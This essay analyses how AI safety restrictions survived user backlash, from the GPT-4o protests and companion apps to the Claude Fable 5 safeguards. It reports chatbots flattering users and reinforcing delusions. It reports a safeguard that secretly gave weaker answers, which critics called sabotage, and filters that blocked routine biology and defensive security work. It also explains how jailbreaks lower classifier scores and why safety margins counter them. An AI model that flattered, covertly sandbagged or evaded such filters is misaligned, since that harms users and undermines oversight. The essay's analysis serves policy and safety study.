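| What made GPT-4o special | 9.5% |
| Changes to model behaviour, including safety measures | 7.9% |
| Notice, replacement and migration | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear topic | 22.8% |

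Posts about trust, rights and notice together make up 31.7% of the total, four times the share about changes to the model's behaviour. Wu also counted demands, and a post could make several. About 22% of posts asked OpenAI to account for itself, for example by explaining a decision or apologising, and 20% asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. Interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that covers routing, "over-safety", unnecessary warnings and guardrails against attachment, were opposed in 10% of posts.

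About 8–10% of the posts concerned safety restrictions. The true figure could be lower, because both categories also include changes of tone unrelated to safety. It could also be higher, because a post demanding the right to switch off the router might be counted as a demand for user autonomy instead. The percentages cover all eight months, so they can't show whether such complaints jumped after people noticed the router in late September.

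People who opposed these interventions mostly disliked the results. They argued in 39% of their posts that the available models were no substitute for GPT-4o, and in 30% they defended its style or the quality of its answers. Only 15% of the posts appealed to users' rights.

Wu hasn't finished checking the classifications. One person recoded the reasons people gave in 200 posts and agreed moderately well with a panel of five language models. Nobody has yet checked the topics or demands this way, so small differences between categories mean little.

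### Whether attachment makes regulation harder

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, almost all from X. Naito sorted them into six categories, with GPT-5 as a second coder, and settled disagreements personally. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. That difference is much too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect who posts on X in each language. The gap also suggests that Lai's English sample understates attachment worldwide.

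Naito's larger claim is that attachment makes people less willing to accept regulation. Naito argues that once users see a model as a companion, they experience a safety update as losing someone, so companies and regulators have only a short time to act. This is plausible, but Naito couldn't test it with the posts. The study didn't record whether anyone accepted or rejected regulation, and people were reacting to a product launch rather than a safety update. Naito supports the claim with a comparison to three earlier cases, including the safety filters on the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the comparison relies on Naito's own rating of how attached users were.

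Later events also count against the strongest version of the claim. OpenAI kept its safety router for subscribers through months of complaints, then retired GPT-4o despite a second protest. Naito's more modest point, that attachment can lead companies to keep old models longer than they otherwise would, fits the events of August 2025 much better.

### Were the newer models colder?

Protesters often said that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. They ran every script five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. An automated grader scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

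| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be chance, but the other two are probably real. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that the grading rules reserve for professionals. The gap in crisis detection was larger than average in one conversation, in which a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

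Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's answers varied more, so people remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it never had a similar following. The researchers say this is because few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

The empathy result is also less conclusive than the paper's title implies. All three models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their usual tone. They tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which lacked the 2025 personality updates, and didn't test the main GPT-5 model that replaced it in ChatGPT. Michael Keeman's own company makes the grader, and no human experts have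 checked its scores.

They also used the API, which may behave quite differently from ChatGPT. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both. A language model played a trusting user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT. They then graded each reply for how often and how strongly it showed certain behaviours.

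In ChatGPT, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o for flattery (0.78 compared with 1.66) and for reinforcing delusions (1.06 compared with 3.57). GPT-4o's total for harmful behaviours was 7.40 in ChatGPT but 12.70 through the API, possibly because OpenAI's safety router worked only in ChatGPT. The study was small, with 14 conversations for each version, and the human graders agreed only moderately with each other.

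If GPT-5 flattered people half as much, it could well have seemed colder to them, even if it recognised their feelings just as well. Users were probably right that something had changed, though "empathy" may be the wrong word for it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) supports this view. GPT-4o scored 8.57 for empathic communication and GPT-5.1 scored 11.27, partly because GPT-4o gave more advice and did less to draw people out. However, OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 more conversational after the protest, so these scores don't show what GPT-5 was like in August.

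*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) gives GPT-5 a warmth score of zero and treats this as objective confirmation of what users felt, but the test probably captured almost no text to score. GPT-5's replies in that test had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o.

People sometimes notice changes that no company has announced. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reported that, in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, about 22% of discussions about models mentioned a companion's personality drifting while the model version stayed the same. Such reports may be accurate. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 through the API with those from a test that one of them, Sam Paech, had run in August. Harmful behaviours far outnumbered protective ones in August but were much rarer in October, although the model's name hadn't changed.

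### Protection or procedure

Most of the recorded complaints weren't about safeguards, but some researchers weren't looking for such complaints. Neither Lai's ten themes nor Naito's six categories include safety restrictions. The categories used by Wu and by Rahimzadeh and colleagues could capture these complaints, but both studies found other grievances more prominent. That is unsurprising for the first removal, which OpenAI hadn't presented as a safety measure.

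Better procedure wouldn't have satisfied everyone, however, because many protesters wanted the model itself. OpenAI handled the February 2026 retirement more carefully, yet daily #keep4o posts peaked around that time. Over the eight months, demands for access to GPT-4o were more than three times as common as demands for a fairer transition.

The qualities protesters valued in GPT-4o were also part of what made it risky. An interviewee in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) admitted being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT but still called GPT-5 "horrible" for its lack of warmth and compassion.

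The demands differed greatly in how much they would have reduced protection for users. OpenAI could have explained its decisions and told users whenever the router switched models without weakening any safeguard. Letting people turn the router off would have removed protection from anyone who did, and bringing back GPT-4o restored a model that was more prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. In August 2025 OpenAI quickly granted the demand for access. It was slower to tell users when the router was switching models, although it had announced the router in advance.

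### Who is missing from the posts

People harmed by GPT-4o had little reason to campaign to keep it. Some had died, and their families turned to courts and journalists. Others may have joined the protest, because someone in the middle of a delusion may well praise the chatbot that encourages it. Anyone GPT-5 had steered away from a crisis probably didn't know it. To fill these gaps, researchers would need to survey a random sample of former GPT-4o users, and ideally their relatives, rather than collect more posts under the same hashtag.

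Satisfied users are missing as well. Altman reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, or about 130,000 for every #keep4o account in Wu's collection. Even within the campaign, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts that Lai studied. The Reddit data include people outside the campaign but also lean towards complaint. Across all the companies and years that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied, 38% of posts were negative and 20% were positive.

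Some people who had benefited from GPT-4o probably kept quiet too, because admitting to a close relationship with a chatbot invites ridicule. In about 6% of the posts Wu classified, users objected to being dismissed, for example as addicted or delusional.

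## Policy reversals at companion apps and ChatGPT's abandoned adult mode

Most people use ChatGPT for something other than companionship, so OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without taking away what most of its customers paid for. But when a companion app restricts romance or sex, some customers lose what they came for and have good reason to complain. These restrictions are also meant to protect children and vulnerable people, so regulators, courts and investors have sometimes pushed for them.

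### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019. Many players used it as a private place for fantasies, often sexual ones, though it isn't strictly a companion app. From July 2020 the game ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI made most business customers use its filters against sexual content and hate speech but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

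In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected players prompting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the game's developer, to act immediately. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, Latitude explains that it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own and switched it on without telling players.

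The filter worked poorly. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose character, a mother, couldn't hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of scenes the filter should have caught but didn't. Latitude also banned players automatically, including some for text the model had written unprompted. Latitude later found unsafe material in both the data it had used to train the game and OpenAI's underlying model.

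Players also complained about privacy. Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if the flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Around the same time, a player revealed a security flaw that had exposed every story in the game. In a sample of 188,000 stories, 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex.

A month later, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. Latitude hadn't known that OpenAI was passing the stories on. The players who objected to strangers reading their fiction had reason to, since the leak came from the safety work.

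Utah Business reported that within about three weeks, the game's rating in Google's app store had fallen from a peak of 4.8 to 2.6. Thousands of people joined the online community of NovelAI, a planned rival that used an open model outside OpenAI's control. Such departures can make a strict filter counterproductive, but nobody counted how many of those people wanted the forbidden content and how many only wanted privacy.

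In August 2021, Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also reached an agreement with OpenAI, described in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own, slower models instead of blocking them. This was an early fallback, but unlike the one in Fable 5, its purpose was to get around a filter that was broader than Latitude's own rules.

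Latitude has since changed its main AI provider. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, its rules still bar the model from writing anything that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The game generates several replies to each input, so if one fails the filter, it can show another that passes. Players face no penalty for triggering the filter, and no human reviews what happened.

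Latitude still forbids this content but has dropped most of the enforcement around it. Much of the change probably made enforcement more precise, since Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with the filters and it no longer punishes people for what the model writes. Part of the change may have made enforcement weaker. Someone who wants the forbidden content can now keep trying without risking an account ban, and Latitude has fewer ways to learn what its filter misses if nobody reads private stories.

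### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which users design a virtual friend, partner or mentor. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reported that it had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. For $69.99 a year, a user could make the chatbot a romantic partner. Replika's former head of AI said the company had leaned into sexual role-play once it realised this brought in subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, its chief executive, disputed that Replika had lured people with promises of sex.

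Some early complaints were about too much sexual content. According to Motherboard, users objected in 2021 that their Replikas kept making sexual advances after they had said no, and some reviewers said this happened even though they had told the chatbot they were under age.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, cited such reviews when it acted against Replika. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and didn't block people even when they said outright that they were children. The Garante ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to immediately stop processing the data of everyone in Italy, and Luka closed the service there.

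At about the same time, Replikas everywhere stopped sexual role-play. Luka hadn't announced the change, and users found out when their partners started answering advances with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with Italy or investors, and that the company wanted to set ethical standards voluntarily. According to The Decoder, she also argued that, with newer and more powerful models, Replika couldn't yet offer unfiltered chat that was safe for everyone. Despite its timing, the Garante's order didn't require Luka to change anything for adults outside Italy.

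Luka at first insisted that the filters would stay. On March 24, after seven weeks of protest, it let customers switch back to the old version, but only if they had joined before February 1. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for these customers' loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". Luka also planned a separate app for romance, designed with psychologists and relationship experts.

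A day later, only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, Kuyda said in Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). That figure may understate demand among paying users, because most eligible users had never paid and the paid version was the one meant to include erotic content. If 2% of all 2 million users switched, that would be 40,000 people, equal to 16% of the number of paying subscribers. Others may not have heard the news yet.

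A week after restoring erotic role-play, Luka asked the Garante to lift the block on Replika. Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that one of the measures Luka cited in its favour was limiting sexual conversations to users active on February 1 and excluding new ones. Luka had presented the same decision to customers as a restoration and to the regulator as a restriction, and both descriptions were accurate.

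The cut-off date was an odd way to protect children. Everyone who joined Replika before February 1 did so without an age check, so the rule restored sexual chat to the users whose ages Luka knew least about. Having to pay would have kept out some minors, and Luka was also introducing age checks, but a rule based on age would have protected children more directly.

In June 2023, Luka went further and promised that users in Italy would get no sexual conversations once the service reopened, only a free version or a paid one that allowed romance. The Garante then suspended its block, subject to several conditions, including that Replika ask for a date of birth at registration and stop children who failed the check from immediately trying again with a different date.

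### What losing a companion did to Replika's users

The abrupt change gave researchers an unusual chance to study what happens when a company alters a companion. One team collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people had written in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Average daily posts rose from 93 before the update to 374 after it, and the share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

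The team also searched for language suggesting poor mental health, such as "I want to die", and found it in 4 posts before the update (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%). Of the 100 posts they read that seemed to concern serious problems, 34 explicitly described the writer's mental health struggles, and 32 of those blamed changes to the chatbot. These numbers are small, and people who post in a forum during a crisis aren't typical users. Still, the posts suggest that the restriction itself hurt some of the vulnerable people such measures are supposed to protect.

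The researchers' explanation is "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual. To test it, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold and rejecting or left it unchanged. The first group expected to mourn much more, at 50.6 on a 100-point scale compared with 8.5. When the scenario included an offer to restore the old version, the figure for a cold companion fell to 39.0, still more than twice the 16.2 among people who got the same offer with an unchanged companion.

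Another experiment, with 302 users, found that improvements can cause mourning too. Some participants imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. They agreed that this version was technically better, but their mourning score was 40.0, compared with 13.9 for people whose companion stayed the same. A plain improvement in language skills raised the score slightly, to 21.4.

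If people react this way to real updates, a companion company will have trouble improving a safety measure without users noticing. A more accurate biology filter refuses biologists less often without removing anything they would miss, but a companion that handles a risky conversation better may seem like a stranger to its user, even if it refuses less often. However, both experiments asked people to imagine an update, and neither mentioned safety. Users might also react less strongly if a company explained a change in advance, which Luka hadn't done.

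### Character.AI's filter and its ban on chats for teenagers

Character.AI lets people create chatbots based on fictional or real characters. Tong reported that the company removed pornographic content around the start of 2023, although a spokesperson later said it had never supported such content. Users of both Replika and Character.AI posted screenshots of chatbots rejecting them and demanded the old versions back. Luka, Replika's maker, relented within weeks, but Character.AI kept its rule.

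One difference was funding. Soon after the change, Character.AI raised more than $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to a person familiar with the deal. Many large venture capital funds avoid investing in pornography because it could damage their reputation. There is no evidence that the investors asked for the filter, but a company raising that much had an obvious reason to keep it.

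Character.AI's customers also had less leverage than Replika's. The service is mostly free, so an angry user often has no subscription to cancel. Its traffic had also grown from under 10,000 visits a month to 65 million in January 2023, so it could lose many users who wanted sexual content with little effect, whereas Replika was selling romance to a quarter of a million subscribers.

The company's second restriction was far harsher because it removed nearly everything for teenagers who came to the site to talk to characters. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025).

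Customers hadn't asked for the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes it to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits over harm to children. In one of them, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports her allegation that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character had drawn him into an emotionally abusive and sexualised relationship.

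Character.AI tried to keep its teenage users by offering them other activities. They could still make videos and streams with the characters, and in the week the ban took effect, the company also launched Stories, a form of interactive fiction (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). Stories keeps the characters but replaces the endless private conversation that plaintiffs had described as dangerous. A teenager who wanted a confidant would presumably find this a poor substitute.

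The ban's effectiveness depends on whether Character.AI can tell who is under 18. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* explains that the company built a model to estimate age, partly from the characters a person chooses to talk to. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but the announcement raised doubts about the age checks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, written while the ban was still in preparation, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one.

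The new model should catch some of those users. But the company counts any teenagers it misses as adults, so a drop in the number of known minors wouldn't prove much. A survey asking teenagers whether they still chat on the site would be better evidence.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, the same month as Character.AI's announcement, OpenAI was instead planning to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. Sam Altman said restrictions meant to protect people's mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users who didn't need them. He promised to "treat adult users like adults", including by allowing erotic conversations for people whose age OpenAI had checked.

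OpenAI first scheduled this "adult mode" for December 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026. In March it delayed the feature again and, later that month, shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives this timeline and summarises the Financial Times report that broke the news.

OpenAI abandoned ChatGPT's adult mode before launching it, so this was a failed plan to loosen restrictions rather than a reversal in the usual sense. Almost all the known pressure against the feature came from people other than customers.

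OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed adult mode. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The advisers worried that sexual conversations would deepen people's emotional dependence on the chatbot. A suicidal person who is in love with a chatbot may be especially easy for it to influence. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths.

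Keeping children out of adult mode was a separate problem. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI, but the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT has 100 million under-age users a week. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have been classified as adults. Even if only 1% of those had tried adult mode, that would have been 120,000 children.

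OpenAI could have reduced that number by treating anyone whose age was uncertain as a child until they proved they were an adult. But more adults would then have had to show identification to use a feature that Altman had promised as a mark of respect for them. Any age estimate involves this trade-off, and customer complaints alone would push a company towards letting minors in.

Engineers also found it difficult to make the models reliably produce sexual content, which OpenAI had trained them to avoid. When the engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out.

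Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web says this objection may have been decisive, but that is hard to know because employees also had doubts and the technical problems might have stopped the launch anyway. OpenAI had just listed the lawsuits among the top risks to its business in an investor document, so they may also have counted against the feature, as they probably had against GPT-4o.

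OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also reports this. Such research would be useful because the advisers' fear was plausible but largely untested. The Replika studies measured what happened when a company removed erotic role-play, so they can't show whether offering it had harmed people.

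### Does outside pressure decide which restrictions last?

These cases suggest that companies lift restrictions when customers object, unless a court, regulator, investor or supplier presses to keep them.

| Restriction | Pressure from customers | Pressure to keep or add it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon: no sexual content involving children | Mostly about errors and privacy | OpenAI, as supplier | Still in the rules |
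| AI Dungeon: staff read flagged private stories | Strong | OpenAI, as supplier | Ended in August 2021 |
| Replika: no erotic role-play for existing customers outside Italy | Strong | None that Luka acknowledged | Withdrawn after seven weeks |
| Replika: no erotic role-play in Italy | The same protest | Italian regulator | Luka promised to keep it |
| Character.AI: no pornographic content | Demands to lift it | Possibly investors | Company stood by it |
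| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Unclear | Lawsuits and lawmakers | Took effect in November 2025 |
| ChatGPT: no erotic conversations | Altman cited adults' frustration with restrictions | Advisers, staff, investors and lawsuits | Kept when OpenAI shelved adult mode |

Replika provides the best evidence for the pattern because Luka treated the same feature differently in different places. It restored sexual chat where only its customers were pressing for a decision, but agreed to give it up in Italy, where a regulator could keep the app closed. The comparison is imperfect because Italians couldn't use Replika at all in March 2023, so Luka had no active Italian customers to lose by agreeing.

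AI Dungeon's private stories fit this pattern less well. Latitude said OpenAI's rules had required it to moderate them by hand, yet manual moderation ended within about four months. OpenAI seems to have accepted Latitude's proposal to send flagged requests to different models instead. Strong outside pressure may therefore preserve the aim of a restriction while leaving the company free to change how it works. That would be a roughly good outcome if the replacement works as well as the original.

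Only one clear case involved customer pressure with no visible opposing pressure, which is too few to establish a rule. The seven restrictions also come from just four companies, and because they are famous cases, they leave out apps that quietly kept an unpopular restriction without outside pressure.

The effect of outside pressure is also hard to separate from that of the seriousness of the harm. Regulators and courts get involved mainly when children are at risk, and companies might keep protections for children without being told to. OpenAI acted against sexual content involving children on AI Dungeon before any known lawsuit or regulator's order over it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare restrictions on adults that a regulator had defended with similar ones it had ignored.

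Revenue could also explain much of the table. Sexual role-play helped sell Replika subscriptions, so withdrawing it threatened the business. OpenAI's investors thought it would add little to ChatGPT, and Character.AI was growing quickly without it. If so, Replika's customers won because its developer, Luka, needed their money, and a regulator might have had to threaten Luka with far more than losing the Italian market to change the result outside Italy.

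Outside pressure that keeps a restriction in place may not make it work. In April 2025, more than two years after its first order, the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that Replika's age checks were still inadequate. Luka has challenged the decision in court. According to IAPP, users could enter a false age over 18 to get in, then change it in their profile without Luka checking again. Customer complaints were unlikely to expose this flaw, because minors who got past the check had little reason to report it.

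## Five safeguards launched with Claude Fable 5 and what became of them

Luka, Character.AI and OpenAI had different customers, investors and legal problems, so it is hard to say why one gave way to complaints and another didn't. Anthropic launched five safeguards with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and they fared very differently. Comparing them avoids some of this difficulty because the company, model and launch date were the same.

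This is the closest thing available to a natural experiment, but a rough one. Nobody assigned the safeguards at random, they protect against different dangers, and the US government intervened three days after the launch. Most of the figures also come from Anthropic.

| Safeguard | At launch | Later changes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on help with developing frontier AI | Deliberately weaker answers, without notice | Open fallbacks, promised within two days | Made visible |
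| Biology and chemistry filter | Almost all biology questions blocked | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks from August 7 | Probably sharpened |
| Cybersecurity filter | Offensive work and much defensive work blocked | Stricter from July 1, then about 60% fewer interventions for some users from September 1 | Mostly sharpened, but loosened for one kind of task |
| Distillation filter | Suspected copying sent to a weaker model | No announced easing | Kept, probably strengthened |
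| Data retention | 30 days, even for firms used to zero retention | Zero retention for eligible firms from September 1, customer-held storage from late November | Loosened for about 12 weeks, then redesigned |

### Fallbacks and the safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5, with all the safeguards, to everyone. It lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

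People presumably mind a fallback to a weaker model less than a refusal, because they still get an answer. But a fallback withholds only the abilities the weaker model lacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test. The company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

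At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions, on average, involved a fallback. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that led to a fallback was probably much smaller. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of a fallback, just under 5% of sessions would contain at least one. In practice, fallbacks were far more concentrated, so a biologist would have seen them all the time and many other people would never have seen one.

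Anthropic caused some of these false positives on purpose. It set the classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin, and made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches harmful requests whose risk the classifier slightly underestimates, and it makes jailbreaks less useful.

A hypothetical classifier scores requests from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous). Every harmful request should score at least 70, but a certain jailbreak disguises requests and lowers their scores by 20. A filter that blocks scores of 70 and above would let through disguised requests that should score up to 89, many of them harmful. A filter that blocks scores of 40 and above would let through only disguised requests that should score below 60, none of which are harmful. But it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40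 and 69.

In this example, both filters catch every undisguised harmful request. A company could therefore shrink its safety margin, please its users and see no change in an ordinary test of harmful requests. It would have to stage attacks on the filter to detect the lost protection.

### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic's launch announcement described four of the safeguards but left out the hidden limits on AI development, which affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic.

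Critics accused the company of sabotage. A researcher who gets a refusal loses a few minutes and asks elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may base an experiment on it and abandon a good idea when the experiment fails. Suspicion also spread far beyond the affected 0.03%, because any AI researcher who got a disappointing answer could wonder whether the safeguard had made it worse.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic promised to switch to visible fallbacks, which it said it couldn't target as narrowly. This is probably because users can see which requests triggered a visible fallback, so anyone trying to evade the filter can rephrase and try again. Anthropic gives the simulated attacker in one of its cyber tests the same advantage. A visible filter may therefore need a wider safety margin to protect as well as a hidden one.

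The visible version treats users more honestly but blocks more of their requests, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it stops as much as the hidden one did. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, describes limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but doesn't mention AI development.

The fastest of the five changes was to a safeguard that affected very little traffic, so the number of blocked requests can't explain its speed. People objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic could promise to end it without first building a better classifier.

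### Biology

Anthropic said it blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it was concerned that well-funded groups might seek help with highly dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model behind Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus, of a kind used to deliver gene therapies. It beat specialised protein models, though Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

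Helpful and harmful biology projects often share their early steps, so a filter has trouble telling them apart. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that step could easily look sinister.

The company chose to launch Fable 5 with an imprecise filter and improve it afterwards. The company says that waiting for a more precise one would have taken weeks or months. To retrain the classifier, staff rewrote its constitution, the set of rules for telling permitted content from restricted content. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment and produced new training data from the rules.

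From August 7, people could get far more answers from Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

Research biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By then, however, those questions went to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8, so the answers were probably better than in June.

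Anthropic's explanation of the update leaves some doubt about whether it only made the classifier more accurate. The classifier got better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, but it also began allowing many requests that had previously fallen inside the safety margin. If the margin shrank by more than the accuracy improved, a jailbreak would be more likely to reach something dangerous. Anthropic's announcement includes no results from attacks on the new version.

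### Cybersecurity

The original cyber filter blocked attempts to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and many other tasks that hackers perform. In recent testing, a Mythos model had written an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests when its classifiers were on. Outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

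The filter also hindered defenders. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 passed routine incident response, threat detection and basic forensic work to Opus.

The US government imposed export controls on June 12 after a report of a way to bypass the safeguards, which led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the stricter classifier described earlier. Researchers at the US Department of Commerce tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

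The company blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily someone could discover it.

A trick that gets Fable 5 to do what weaker models already do would score low on the first of these criteria, however widely it spread. A standard like this might have made the June response milder, or at least more predictable.

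Government pressure had made the filter stricter, which hurt users. In July, many of them concluded that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that an outside benchmarking company took a day to show that the model was the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The problem continued after the summer. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo cites Anthropic's footnote attributing the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

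Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with a less obstructive filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Some of the reduction came from a more precise classifier, which fired less often on defensive tasks such as writing secure code, repairing known flaws and responding to incidents, the last of which was one of Lee's examples.

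The rest came from a rule change in Fable 5.1, which lets people search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocks such searches in compiled binaries, the form that computers run, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

Allowing these searches loosens the safeguard, since attackers can read open-source code too. But the loss of protection is probably small. In a test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of attempts, while Opus 5, which already allowed these searches, found one in 79.4%.

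Mythos 5.1 was much stronger at the next stage, writing exploits. Given known flaws in Firefox, it produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's filter is still meant to block exploit writing, so Anthropic made concessions mainly where the model offered attackers nothing new.

### Checking people instead of requests

Filtering requires inferring a person's motives from a request. For specialists, Anthropic instead checks who they are and then removes some of the filters. It calls this trusted access. The program began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave the first Mythos model to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software. Those users could upgrade to Mythos 5 in June.

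Anthropic planned to let more security organisations apply, though Axios reported at the launch that the company had no clear timeline. Anthropic also promised a small programme for biologists. OpenAI had a similar system, which gave unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, governments and companies.

By November, biomedical and security organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another approach, in which people receive the results of the model's work but cannot control it directly. An attacker can do much less with a finished patch or a security alert than with a model that takes instructions. Claude Security, a product for business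 customers, uses Mythos 5.1 in this way to scan code and suggest repairs.

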